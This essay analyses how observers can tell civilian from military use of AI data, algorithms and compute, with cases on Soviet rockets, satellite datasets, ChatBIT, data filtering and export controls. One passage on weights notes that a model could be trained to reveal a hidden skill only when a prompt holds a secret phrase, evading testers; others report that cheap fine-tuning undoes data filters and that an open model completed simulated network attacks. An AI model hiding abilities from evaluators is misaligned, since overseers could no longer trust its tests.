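# Telling civilian from military use of data, algorithms and compute, and why compute is seen as the best control point

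## Model inputs and what distinguishability means

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn tasks from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers make them from three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). All three are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. A hospital and an air force can buy the same chips, collect the same public text and run the same training code.

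A government may learn that a rival has built several large data centres and still not know whether they will serve drug research, missile design or both. Distinguishability is political scientists' term for how easily an observer can tell whether a technology is serving civilian or military ends. Controllability, a separate property, is how easily an authority can count and withhold an input, whatever its use. An input can have one property without the other, and the claim that compute is the best place to control AI draws on both.

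### How the inputs combine

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls data, algorithms and compute the "AI triad". Data is the raw material, such as text, images, sound and sensor readings. Algorithms include the code that defines a model's architecture (the layout of its parts) and the method of training it. Compute is the processing that runs the algorithms on the data, and the word also covers the chips that do it. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. All three inputs depend on skilled people, and compute also depends on electricity.

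Today's leading models rely on deep learning. They consist of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the computer feeds an example through the layers, measures how far the output misses the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A language model, for example, may be trained to predict the next word of a sentence. After a very large number of repetitions, the weights encode what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has, for practical purposes, copied the model. The compute needed for training grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of passes over the data, because each increases the number of operations.

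The first and largest stage of training is pre-training, in which developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad general knowledge that is not specialised for any particular task.

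Fine-tuning adapts a pre-trained model to a particular task. Developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which adjusts its weights for that task. The *International AI Safety Report* gives radiological images as an example of such a dataset. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives a military example, in which a model pre-trained to recognise objects in general could be fine-tuned on satellite and sensor data to pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles. The procedure is the same in both cases, and only the dataset differs. Fine-tuning also costs little compared with pre-training. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model.

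Inference means running an input through a finished model's weights to get an output. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but popular services run many copies at once, so most AI compute goes to inference rather than training. Earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and bigger pre-training runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training done after pre-training and from extra compute during inference.

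Two features of this sequence matter to an outside observer. First, civilian and military development can follow the same path through all of pre-training, the most visible and expensive stage, and diverge only at fine-tuning or in use. Second, training does not use up the chips, so a data centre that trained a model last month can run it this month, for whoever has access, and switch to an unrelated job the month after.

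### Why a rival state wants to know

States have no higher authority to protect them, so each one arms itself and watches the others. It can see their equipment more easily than their intentions. If one state builds something for its own safety and a neighbour takes it for preparation to attack, the neighbour arms in response. The first state then sees its own suspicions confirmed, and both end up less safe. International-relations scholars call this the security dilemma. In Robert Jervis's classic 1978 account, its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell forces built for attack from forces built for defence.

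AI does not fit the pattern neatly. Suppose a state builds a very large computing centre and says that it is for medicine and commerce. A rival that wrongly believes this may fall behind in military technology. If the rival instead wrongly suspects a military programme, it will start one of its own in response, giving the first state a real programme to worry about. Hickey argues that states will face this choice constantly with foundation models, the large pre-trained models that developers adapt to many tasks. These models promise economic gains that no major state will want to forgo, and they can also strengthen its armed forces. An observer should therefore expect wide adoption from both peaceful and hostile states, and cannot use it to tell them apart.

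### What distinguishability measures

The informational half of the security dilemma originally concerned whether states could tell if a rival's weapons were for attack or defence. In *Dual-use Distinguishability*, Volpe (2019) asked instead whether observers could tell a state that wanted nuclear energy from one that wanted nuclear weapons, and how industrial 3D-printing, a new manufacturing method, might change the answer. He found that printing could make investments in energy indistinguishable from a weapons programme, but that the digital files it uses could also make patterns of peaceful production more transparent. On this account, distinguishability can rise or fall as a technology and the practices around it change.

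Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extended the idea from nuclear programmes to weapons in general. They define distinguishability as "the relative ease of detecting whether a state is pursuing military or civilian activities". This differs slightly from the wording of the 2019 article, which is mostly about motives. The difference matters because a state might run a reactor purely for electricity while valuing the option of a bomb. Inspectors may be able to establish that the activity is civilian, but they can only infer the state's mixed motives.

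Four attributes go into the assessment. The starting point is the technology's physical properties. A warship differs from a merchant ship in size, shape and material, while some disease agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic. The second attribute is the development pathway, meaning the steps a state takes to produce the finished item. If civilian and military versions are made with the same equipment and methods, a state can do most of the work of building a weapon while describing it as peaceful. The third is doctrine and deployment, or how and where a state uses the technology, which can leave visible patterns even where the hardware is similar. The fourth is how quickly a state could turn a civilian capability into a military one, because slow conversion gives others time to notice.

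Vaynman and Volpe combine the four attributes into a single score of low or high, judging which matters most when they conflict. Nuclear technology scores low on the basis of all four. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so its physical properties do not reveal its purpose. The civilian and military pathways overlap until the final step of building the weapon. A state can present a weapons programme as a peaceful fuel programme. The more fissile material it has accumulated for peaceful reasons, the faster it could convert to military use.

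The distinguishability score is meant to describe the technology, not the observer's ability to monitor it. Vaynman and Volpe hold that ability constant, reasoning that better satellites make everything easier to see without making two similar objects less similar. In practice, monitoring ability and distinguishability tend to change together, which makes historical cases hard to interpret.

Telling civilian from military use is different from telling offence from defence, though the two are easy to confuse. An observer can tell at once that a battleship is military, because it carries heavy guns and armour that no freighter has, but not whether its owner means to guard a coast or blockade someone else's. With a warehouse of computer chips, the offence-defence question barely makes sense. Hickey puts the civilian-military question first because an observer has to establish that a capability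 is military before asking what kind of military purpose it has, and because only the civilian-military question applies at every stage of making an AI model.

The argument about order is sound, but distinguishing civilian from military use reduces the uncertainty behind the security dilemma without removing it. Knowing that a use is civilian is only partly reassuring. Hickey expects foundation models to raise state power indirectly, by lifting productivity, trade and science, and a richer state can afford a stronger army. Military uses are not all threatening either, since armies also run payrolls and hospitals.

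### Soviet rockets, 1962 to 1971

The best worked example comes from Cold War rocketry. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, and the early Soviet programme used nearly the same rocket for both. According to a declassified fact book from the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the launcher that US analysts labelled SL-3 was a modified SS-6 intercontinental missile with an upper stage added. The Soviet Union used it to launch the crewed Vostok spacecraft as well as reconnaissance, scientific and weather satellites.

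Saving money explains much of this. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of December 1973, a US assessment now published by The Black Vault, noted that the early space programmes used hardware already available, which kept costs down and made success highly likely. Outsiders could therefore be unable to tell the programmes apart even if nobody meant to deceive them.

Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program* (2015) records that on 5 December 1962 the US Director of Central Intelligence published the first in a series of estimates on the Soviet space programme. The analysts believed that they had identified the major launch facilities, but they also reported, in a passage Vaynman and Volpe quote, that the civilian and military programmes "have used the same boosters and launching facilities". They therefore could not tell which programme a rocket belonged to by seeing it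 on its pad.

That uncertainty hindered negotiations in 1964, when the two governments tried to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. The United States asked for extensive on-site inspections, and it asked to inspect both missile sites and space-launch sites because it could not tell them apart by looking. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

Over the following years, space launchers and missiles diverged. According to a 1967 US estimate, reproduced on the space-history site Astronautix, the Soviet space program relied entirely on military boosters from 1957 to mid-1965. After that, space launchers grew larger to lift heavier payloads, while still burning liquid fuel and flying from well-known sites with a great deal of support equipment. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was placing its missiles in hardened underground silos, and later on mobile launchers that had no civilian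 purpose. In a 1971 estimate, US analysts easily separated the two families, explaining that more complicated space missions had required their own boosters and launch facilities. By the time of the SALT negotiations of the 1970s, which produced the first limits on long-range missiles, Washington had stopped demanding inspections.

Three of the four attributes changed in this case. The rockets looked different, they came from different lines of development, and the two programmes put them in different places. The fourth, speed of conversion, presumably changed too, because a large liquid-fuelled rocket on a famous launch pad is a poor substitute for a missile in a silo.

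Some scholars instead credit better satellites for the arms agreements. American reconnaissance also improved over the decade, and Richelson observes that the successive estimates reflected growing US capabilities as well as a growing Soviet programme. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 analysts pointed to differences in the rockets and launch sites, and that the 1962 analysts could already see the sites but still could not tell civilian from military use. This is good evidence that divergence mattered, but weaker evidence that it was enough to produce the agreements, particularly because both governments had stronger reasons to want a deal after the Cuban missile crisis and once their arsenals had become roughly equal.

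By the early 1970s Americans could tell that a given Soviet rocket was a space launcher and not a missile. They still could not conclude that it was doing civilian work, because most Soviet space launches since about the mid-1960s had carried satellites with military or intelligence missions, according to launch records released by the Nixon Library. How easily a technology's uses can be told apart depends on which uses are compared. Telling a spy satellite from a weather satellite, for example, can be much harder than telling a missile from a space launcher. Anyone who calls an AI input distinguishable therefore has to specify which uses can be told apart.

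### Hickey's argument about inputs

Hickey, who wrote *The GPT Dilemma* at the AI company OpenAI, applies this way of thinking to AI stage by stage. His stages are the inputs, the capabilities of the finished model, the system built around it, and its deployment. His case about the inputs comes down to five steps:

1. Foundation models can do many kinds of work, and moving one from a civilian task to a military task costs far less than it did with older, narrower AI.
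2. States will therefore use them throughout their economies and also in their armed forces, and outsiders will have to work out which use they are looking at.
3. Every such model needs data, algorithms and compute, whatever its eventual task, so an observer who sees only the inputs learns little about the task.
4. Inputs give a state only a latent capacity. It must still train a model, adapt it, join it to military equipment and test it before the inputs have any military effect.
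5. Inputs are therefore generally "the least distinguishable, but also the least militarily threatening" part of the process.

Hickey illustrates the third step in one sentence, writing that compute set aside for climate modelling "can equally support simulations for strategic military planning". He does not compare the two jobs or say what each would need from a computer, so the example makes the point vivid but does not prove it.

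Hickey gives the fourth step less support than the third. He says in one line that inputs confer latent capacity, and supports this mostly in his later discussion of conversion costs, where he mentions research for specific military uses, matching models to military hardware, and testing. The step was more secure in July 2024 than it is now. If a growing share of a model's ability comes from compute spent while it runs, then chips are part of the working system as well as an ingredient that a state buys years ahead of any military effect. A state that already has a capable general model and a large stock of chips may need only a modest dataset and some engineering to create a new military application, at least for tasks such as intelligence analysis that need no new weapon. The step holds up better for anything that has to fly or shoot.

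At the early steps, an observer sees things that are not yet dangerous but are hard to classify as civilian or military. Waiting makes them easier to classify, but by then they may already be dangerous. A missile in its silo, for example, was easy to identify but also ready to launch.

Hickey attaches a rating to most parts of the process:

| Stage | Component | Distinguishability, as Hickey rates it |
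|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low |
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| Inputs | Compute | Low to medium |
| Model | Generalisability | No level given; falls as models generalise |
| Model | Domain knowledge | No level given; falls as ability in key domains improves |
| Model | Uncertainty about capabilities | No level given; falls as uncertainty grows |
| System | Hardware | High |
| System | Software | Medium |
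| System | Information environment | Medium |
| Deployment | Specialisation | No level given; rises as civilian and military versions specialise |
| Deployment | Spillover of capabilities | No level given; falls as civilian advances carry over to military use |

These ratings are Hickey's own judgements, not measurements. He publishes no scoring rule or test that would let a second person arrive at "very low" for algorithms and "low" for data. The table also only partly supports his general claim that inputs are the least distinguishable stage. He rates inputs below the system stage, but he gives only directions of change for the model and deployment stages, not levels, so the table doesn't show that inputs rank below them.

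Vaynman and Volpe were more systematic. Their online appendix contains a code book and a dataset behind their scores for 24 technologies, all of them weapons or weapon platforms. They deliberately excluded means of production and components, such as microprocessors, so Hickey's rating of compute is his own extension of their framework. They do remark that most of the technologies they excluded would be rated indistinguishable, which agrees with the direction of his ratings, but they did not score them.

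Their four attributes apply at least roughly to compute. A chip in a university is physically identical to the same model of chip in a defence laboratory. The two share a development pathway, since one factory line makes both. Conversion between civilian and military use is very fast because it only requires loading different software. Only deployment helps much in telling the two uses apart, through the identity of the owner, the location of the building and the security around it. By these measures, compute scores low on distinguishability.

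Hickey's reasons for going as far as "medium" are not equally strong. One is that chips for use in the field need durability, security and reliability more than speed, so military hardware may look different from commercial hardware. This could help distinguish military from civilian use, though he concedes that it helps less with intelligence analysis or weapons research, which could use ordinary chips. He also notes that a data centre's power consumption, water use and heat may show that someone is training a large model. But these signs don't show whether the purpose is civilian or military, because a large training run gives off the same heat whether a ministry of health or a ministry of defence owns it.

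### Counting an input and knowing its use

Hickey lists four things an observer of compute would have to do: track the hardware, establish whether it is being used for foundation models at all, tell training from inference, and tell civilian from military purposes. Tracking the hardware is a matter of controllability. Distinguishability concerns the hardware's purpose, which an observer could fail completely to identify even while tracking the hardware well.

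AI chips are high in controllability but low in distinguishability. A customs officer inspecting a crate of a thousand identical chips can count them, read their specifications, record the buyer and block the shipment without knowing what the chips are for. But the inspection would not reveal whether they were going to a weather service or a missile design bureau. Even if the buyer answered honestly, the chips' use could change within a week of delivery.

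Some fine-tuning data has high distinguishability and low controllability, the reverse of the chips. One example is a folder of satellite photographs in which analysts have marked every mobile missile launcher. Anyone who opens it can see that its likely use is military, but the owner can copy it in minutes and send it abroad, and no authority can count the copies.

Sastry and colleagues make the leading case for governing AI through compute, based on four properties: AI hardware is detectable, people can be denied access to it, its quantity is measurable, and a few firms dominate its supply chain. These properties make chips easier to find, count and withhold, but they do not show what the chips are being used for. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside. To identify them, the owners would have to monitor and report how customers use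 the machines, which raises privacy concerns, and separate AI work from the other computing that most data centres also do.

A technology can be controlled even when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Nuclear technology scores low on all four attributes, yet inspectors have monitored it for decades. In 1967 a senior US official observed that governments could often locate nuclear facilities by their own means, but usually could not determine what went on inside without inspection. The same could be said of data centres today. States addressed the nuclear problem by letting the International Atomic Energy Agency inside to verify peaceful use. Vaynman and Volpe think this was tolerable because nuclear plants reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces or economy.

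If an authority can count an input but cannot see how it is used, it can refuse the input to a buyer or a whole country, but the refusal will affect hospitals as well as armies. Hickey, who favours compute as the control point, acknowledges that regulating and monitoring it is a coarse tool because restrictions will often reduce both civilian and military capacity. To target military use more precisely, the authority needs information that the chip does not carry, such as who is buying it, what software it runs, or what data that software is learning from.

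## Training data

The same chip can serve a weather service or a missile programme, so an inspector may learn more about a developer's purpose from the training data than from the hardware. Text collected for pre-training reveals almost nothing about that purpose, but a small labelled set collected for fine-tuning can reveal a good deal if the owner grants access to it.

### General data and task-specific data

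Developers who want a capable language model gather as much good text as possible, so a model for a bank and a model for a military will be pre-trained on mostly the same text. Both datasets will include pages on ballistics, chemistry and military history because the internet includes them, and finding those pages would not prove that a model was intended for military use.

Even very large training sets can be searched. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) for documents relevant to biological weapons. A list of suspicious terms cleared about 92% of the pre-training documents, and a small language model could then review the rest. The search took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An inspector with full access could run a similar search, but it would only show which topics the data covers. That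 would not distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a weapons programme, since both want a model that knows virology.

Specialised pre-training data narrows the range of likely uses but does not show whether they are civilian or military. Someone inspecting a dataset made up entirely of protein sequences would learn little more than that its owner worked in biology.

Hickey expects an inspector to learn more about a developer from fine-tuning data, which is chosen for a particular task, than from the larger and more general pre-training set. But fine-tuning is cheap, so a developer could do it again after the inspection, and the civilian data the inspector saw would be a poor guide to the model's eventual use.

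### Flood damage and missile launchers

An organisation could adapt a model that recognises objects in photographs to analyse satellite pictures by fine-tuning it on pictures labelled for flood damage, then on pictures labelled for missile launchers. Researchers have built datasets for both tasks in separate projects.

The damage dataset is xBD, which Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) built for the public xView2 contest. It contains 22,068 images from 19 natural disasters, with 850,736 building outlines. Annotators graded each building on a four-step scale from "no damage" to "destroyed". They also outlined flood water, which they defined as water visible where nobody would normally expect it.

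The launcher set appears in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020). Its labels mark launch pads, missiles, the vehicles that carry and fire the missiles, and groups of those vehicles. In one version, about half of the samples show none of these. The researchers took those samples from locations 5 kilometres away from the positive examples so the model would learn what an ordinary landscape looks like.

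What an inspector would learn depends on how much of each set the owner opened:

| What the inspector can see | Flood-damage set | Missile-launcher set |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted files | Their size | Their size |
| Pictures without labels | Towns before and after disasters | Air-defence sites mixed with ordinary landscape |
| Where the pictures were taken | Places with well-known disasters | Places with missile sites, and their surroundings |
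| Labels | Damage grades and flood water | Launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles |

The technical quality of the images would not help tell civilian from military training data. Gupta and colleagues aimed for images in which each pixel covers less than 0.8 metres of ground, while the missile project used images at 1 metre per pixel, so the civilian images are, if anything, sharper.

The labels are the best evidence of what a dataset is for, but they can be ambiguous. Few civilian organisations need to find missile launch vehicles, but an institute that monitors arms treaties might. The damage labels are also ambiguous. An air force that wants to know whether its bombs destroyed a building needs much the same grades, and a collapsed roof looks similar from above whatever caused the collapse.

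Knowing who made a dataset can also mislead an inspector. Two people who helped create xBD, a disaster-relief dataset, worked at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency helped make some of the imagery available. An inspector who judged xBD by its makers would class it as military.

Other datasets mix civilian and military subjects from the start. xView, the forerunner of xBD, has over a million labelled objects in 60 classes, according to *Building Disaster Damage Assessment in Satellite Imagery with Multi-Temporal Fusion* (2020). *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020) describes a set of a million satellite images in 62 classes, which a US intelligence research agency released in 2017. That set includes airstrips, tunnel openings and shipyards as well as ponds and flooded roads, so a model trained on all of it could serve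 civilian or military purposes.

Switching between the two tasks takes little compute. Gupta and colleagues trained their starter model for finding buildings, a lightly modified entry from an earlier contest, for seven days on eight graphics processors, or about 1,340 processor-hours. At $4 an hour, a recent price for an H100, that would cost roughly $5,400. An H100 would need fewer hours, since it is much faster than any graphics processor on sale in 2019.

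Labelling is the expensive part, because someone has to find enough launchers, outline them and check the work. But once a state has labelled images of both floods and launchers, it can switch from training on one set to the other within days. An inspector who found only flood pictures in a data centre would therefore have little assurance about how it would be used the following week.

### ChatBIT

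ChatBIT, a Chinese chatbot that answers questions on military subjects, is a documented case of a military fine-tune. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) described how they made it by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion weights from the US company Meta, on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online. Two of the six researchers worked at the Academy of Military Sciences, a research institution of the Chinese armed forces. The team used LLaMA even though Meta's licence forbids military use, as The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* points out.

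ChatBIT scored only 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same Meta model, on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. These measures are a weak test of whether an answer is true, and an even weaker test of whether an intelligence officer could use it. The case is good evidence that converting a general model to military use is easy, but it does little to show that the conversion gave anyone a military advantage.

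It also shows how a dataset can become military through selection alone. The records came from the open internet, so none of them had to be secret or unusual. Outsiders know about the selection because the researchers published a paper on it. A government that wanted to hide such a project would not publish one.

### Scoring data on the four attributes

Vaynman and Volpe did not score training data, but their four attributes can be applied to it.

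Opening a dataset may show whether it is for military use, because its labels may name a weapon. Until someone opens the file, the only physical property to examine is how much storage it takes up.

Civilian and military teams develop training data in mostly the same way. They can buy images from the same satellites and outline objects with the same software, and their work differs only in what they choose to label. Converting a civilian dataset to military use takes days. Deployment makes the two uses slightly easier to tell apart, since armed forces keep sensitive data on closed networks, but a dataset in use produces no visible pattern like that of a missile on a mobile launcher.

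Training data therefore scores low, which agrees with Hickey's rating. The exception is a narrow, labelled dataset that its owner lets an inspector read.

### When export law reaches training data

Licensing officials face a problem similar to the inspector's. Export-control lists name items that need a government licence before they leave the country, and officials have to decide whether a dataset falls under one of the entries. In a 2026 backgrounder for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann explains how a dataset could be covered.

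The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that sets common standards for exports of arms and dual-use goods, controls "technology" as well as equipment. Technology here means the specific information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. It can take the form of tables, models and other technical data, so training data could plausibly count. (Software has a test of its own.)

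The main hurdle is that a technology control covers only information "required" for a particular listed item to reach or exceed the performance that the list controls. The owner of the launcher pictures would need a licence to export them if a listed targeting system could not reach its controlled performance without them, but probably not if they only saved an analyst some time. General pre-training text is unlikely to count as required, because no particular weapon depends on it.

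Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are generally exempt. The exemption would cover xBD, which its makers released for a public contest. ChatBIT's records came from the web and might be exempt too, although it is less clear whether a private compilation of public records qualifies.

Some unlisted data can still fall under "catch-all" controls if it is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Officials need to know about the recipient to apply these controls, because the contents of the file don't determine whether they apply.

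Brockmann suggests looking for intent in how people have prepared the data. Raw images are of little use for training a model until someone structures, labels and trims them, and those choices increasingly reflect the model's intended use. He makes an exception for methods that learn from large unlabelled datasets, as most pre-training does.

Brockmann also thinks it helps regulators that many arms makers collect and label their own data or commission a private set. That makes it easier to show that a weapon requires the data, much as separate designs made Soviet rockets easier to classify. This doesn't help when an arms maker buys a general dataset off the shelf, and he accepts that controls can't cover all such data without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

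Enforcement is harder than classification. Exporters almost always send data electronically, so customs officers don't see it, and authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers don't realise that they are exporters. Brockmann would like governments to publish how they interpret "required", which would help honest exporters but do little to stop dishonest ones.

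### Personal data

Some datasets can be recognised as military by their labels. Personal data is harder to classify, because companies collect it for commercial purposes and an army can use it unchanged. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that personal data needs its own controls.

Their argument starts from the current military uses of AI, which are more often surveillance and target selection than weapons design. These uses depend on personal information. Companies collect this information to sell advertisements and answer searches. AI developers then scrape it from the web or buy it from data brokers, and train commercial models on it. Attackers can recover some of a model's training data just by querying it. A foreign army could therefore get personal information from a commercial model even where the law forbids the sale of the original records.

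Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that limits on compute or the release of weights do not address the problem, because an AI system's distinctive feature is what it has learned. They want developers to remove personal data from training sets and governments to extend restrictions on data to the models trained on it.

The paper cites three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, that used personal information in selecting targets in Gaza, but notes that none of them is a foundation model. The cases show that personal data matters for targeting, but not whether a commercial model has ever supplied it. The paper's evidence on commercial models is mostly proposals and sales pitches, such as a plan to use an image generator to help Pentagon computers interpret battlefields, which has little to do with personal records. Extraction attacks do work, but the scattered fragments they draw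 out of a chatbot are a poor substitute for a database that an intelligence service can buy or steal.

The same location history can help a shop choose its advertisements and an army find someone, so no inspector could sort the civilian copies from the military ones. Khlaaf and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing to control data based on what it contains, regardless of who wants it. Their proposal depends on whether developers can keep the data out of models and whether states can keep it from crossing borders.

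### What removing data achieves

Developers have tried filtering dangerous scientific knowledge out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving out documents that their filter had flagged. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biology relevant to weapons without harming their performance on unrelated subjects. The effect lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as long as protections added after pre-training.

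Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model could undo the filter for under $100.

In a similar experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. Performance on viral proteins fell, most of all in the largest models, while performance on other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the removed data then restored the lost ability, and cost about $80 for the largest model. Such a filter may stop an amateur who cannot assemble the missing data, but a state weapons programme could presumably assemble it.

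O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could still use the knowledge filtered out of training when a user supplied it in the prompt. The same would probably hold for personal data. Removing it from training would stop a model from recalling a person's details, but an intelligence service could paste those details in from its own files.

Removing training data works less well when the unwanted skill comes from ordinary material. The Chinese company Moonshot had this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during development. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

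Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the security data. The test was to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
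| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal reduced a 57-point gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The rest of the gain most likely remained because a model needs largely the same skills to write and repair software as to break it. If so, there is no separate set of hacking data for a developer to delete or an inspector to find.

The released model retained considerable hacking ability. In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos, which Anthropic released in June and keeps under restricted access. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Kimi completed the whole attack on the smaller network in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two, and each of Kimi's successes cost about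 $42. The networks had no human defenders, so a real company might have stopped either model. The institute did not need to modify Kimi or trick it into cooperating.

### Limits on moving data across borders

Governments have also tried to keep the data itself within their borders. A US executive order of February 2024 restricts certain transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive personal data to "countries of concern". The order mentions the use of such data to create and refine AI.

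The Justice Department put it into effect with a rule that came into force in April 2025 and names six countries, among them China and Russia. The rule defines "bulk" with numerical thresholds, including precise location data from more than 1,000 devices, health records of more than 10,000 people and genomes of more than 100. Officials can apply these thresholds without determining whether the buyer is civilian or military.

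Khlaaf and colleagues objected in 2024 that the order did not cover models, although a model can reveal its training data. The later rule narrows that gap. One of its examples treats selling access to a chatbot as a prohibited transfer if the seller should know that users can get the chatbot to repeat health records from its training data.

Limits of this kind work on companies that sell data openly but cannot affect copies already abroad, so they can slow the growth of a foreign collection but not shrink it.

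Secrecy makes datasets harder to check, especially the most revealing ones. A set of labelled pictures of launchers shows which launchers its owner has found, and therefore how good the owner's reconnaissance is, so no state would willingly show it to a rival.

Synthetic data, which is generated by software rather than collected, offers a way around some controls. Researchers already use it to study building damage. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes a dataset made by cutting individual damaged buildings out of xBD's tsunami images and blending them into images of undamaged places. The same technique could put launchers into images of empty fields, so a state with only a few real photographs of launchers could turn them into many training examples.

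A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this to an Anthropic model when it built Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that, if the accusation is true, distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so its model's answers would have contained little hacking material to copy. Any protection this gave was temporary, because the next version of Kimi learned to hack during further training.

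Synthetic data is a better substitute for pictures than for records of what particular people did. Software can generate large numbers of plausible pictures of launchers, and these are useful for training because a model only has to learn what launchers look like in general. An army that wants to know a particular person's movements has to get the real records, so limits on the transfer of personal data are more likely to make a difference than limits on pictures or text.

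## Algorithms and trained weights

Hickey rates algorithms "very low" for distinguishability, the lowest rating in his table. Under algorithms he discusses the general methods of machine learning, which anyone can read about, the engineering details that leading companies keep secret, and the weights of finished models, although weights are strictly a product of training rather than an input to it.

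The rating fits the methods and the secret details, but it fits weights less well because running a narrow model can show its purpose. A company that keeps weights on its own servers can cut off users, but nobody can take weights back once they are public.

### Why one method serves a shop and an army

Suppose a shop wants a model that recognises shoes in customers' photographs, and an army wants one that finds missile launchers in satellite pictures. Both can train it with the same program. The program guesses what each picture x shows, measures how far the guess is from the correct label y, and adjusts the weights w to reduce that error, L:

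w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this with the next picture, many thousands of times. Shoes and launchers enter the procedure only as x and y, so the two customers can use the same code with different pictures and labels. Someone reading the code could tell that the model takes images, and roughly how large it is, but not what the images show.

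These methods are also impossible to count or withhold. SIPRI's backgrounder describes deep-learning algorithms as building blocks of any AI system, so developers usually publish and share them widely.

### Secret know-how

Companies do not publish some of what they know about training, such as how to mix the training data, which settings keep a long run stable, and how to spread the work over thousands of chips and recover when some fail.

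This know-how is easier to withhold than a published method because few companies have it, and they already have commercial reasons to keep it secret. But engineers change jobs, and methods improve so quickly that an old secret may soon be of little use.

Keeping know-how secret does not make it easier to classify as civilian or military. An engineer who can keep a large training run stable for a drug company can do the same for a defence ministry. Checking would also be risky for the company, because an inspector would have to read the secrets it most wants to keep from rivals.

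### What a file of weights shows

A model's weights take up little space. At two bytes per weight, a model with 13 billion weights, like the one behind ChatBIT, fills 26 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights fills about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Hickey warns that files this small are easy to move or steal without anyone noticing.

A file of trained weights contains long tables of numbers. Their arrangement indicates the model's size and architecture, but someone has to run the model to find out what it can do. This works well for a narrow model. For example, a detector's purpose is fairly clear if its only possible answers are "launch pad", "missile" and "launch vehicle".

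Testing a general model shows its abilities but not whether its use is civilian or military, since both kinds of model are trained on much the same text. The owner could also hide a skill from testers by training the model to show it only when the prompt contains a secret phrase.

Algorithms and trained weights are also harder to track because they can be copied perfectly. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and compare the result with a plant's records, and a missing kilogram is evidence that someone has diverted it. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a check against the owner's records finds nothing missing. A digital fingerprint can prove that two files are identical, but not that no other copies exist. An owner who deletes every known copy likewise cannot prove that none survives, and a surviving copy works as well as the original.

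Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes apply to the three kinds of algorithm roughly as follows:

| Attribute | Published methods | Secret know-how | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Code that names no use | Notes, internal code and memory | Numbers, though a narrow model's outputs may name its use |
| Development pathway | Shared | Shared | Shared until fine-tuning |
| Deployment | No visible pattern | The employer is a clue | The owner of the servers is a clue |
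| Speed of conversion | Immediate | As fast as engineers can change projects | Immediate with a new prompt, or days with fine-tuning |

A rating of "very low" is fair for methods, know-how and the weights of a general model. The weights of a narrow model should be rated higher if the owner lets an inspector run the model, much like a narrow labelled dataset that an inspector is allowed to read.

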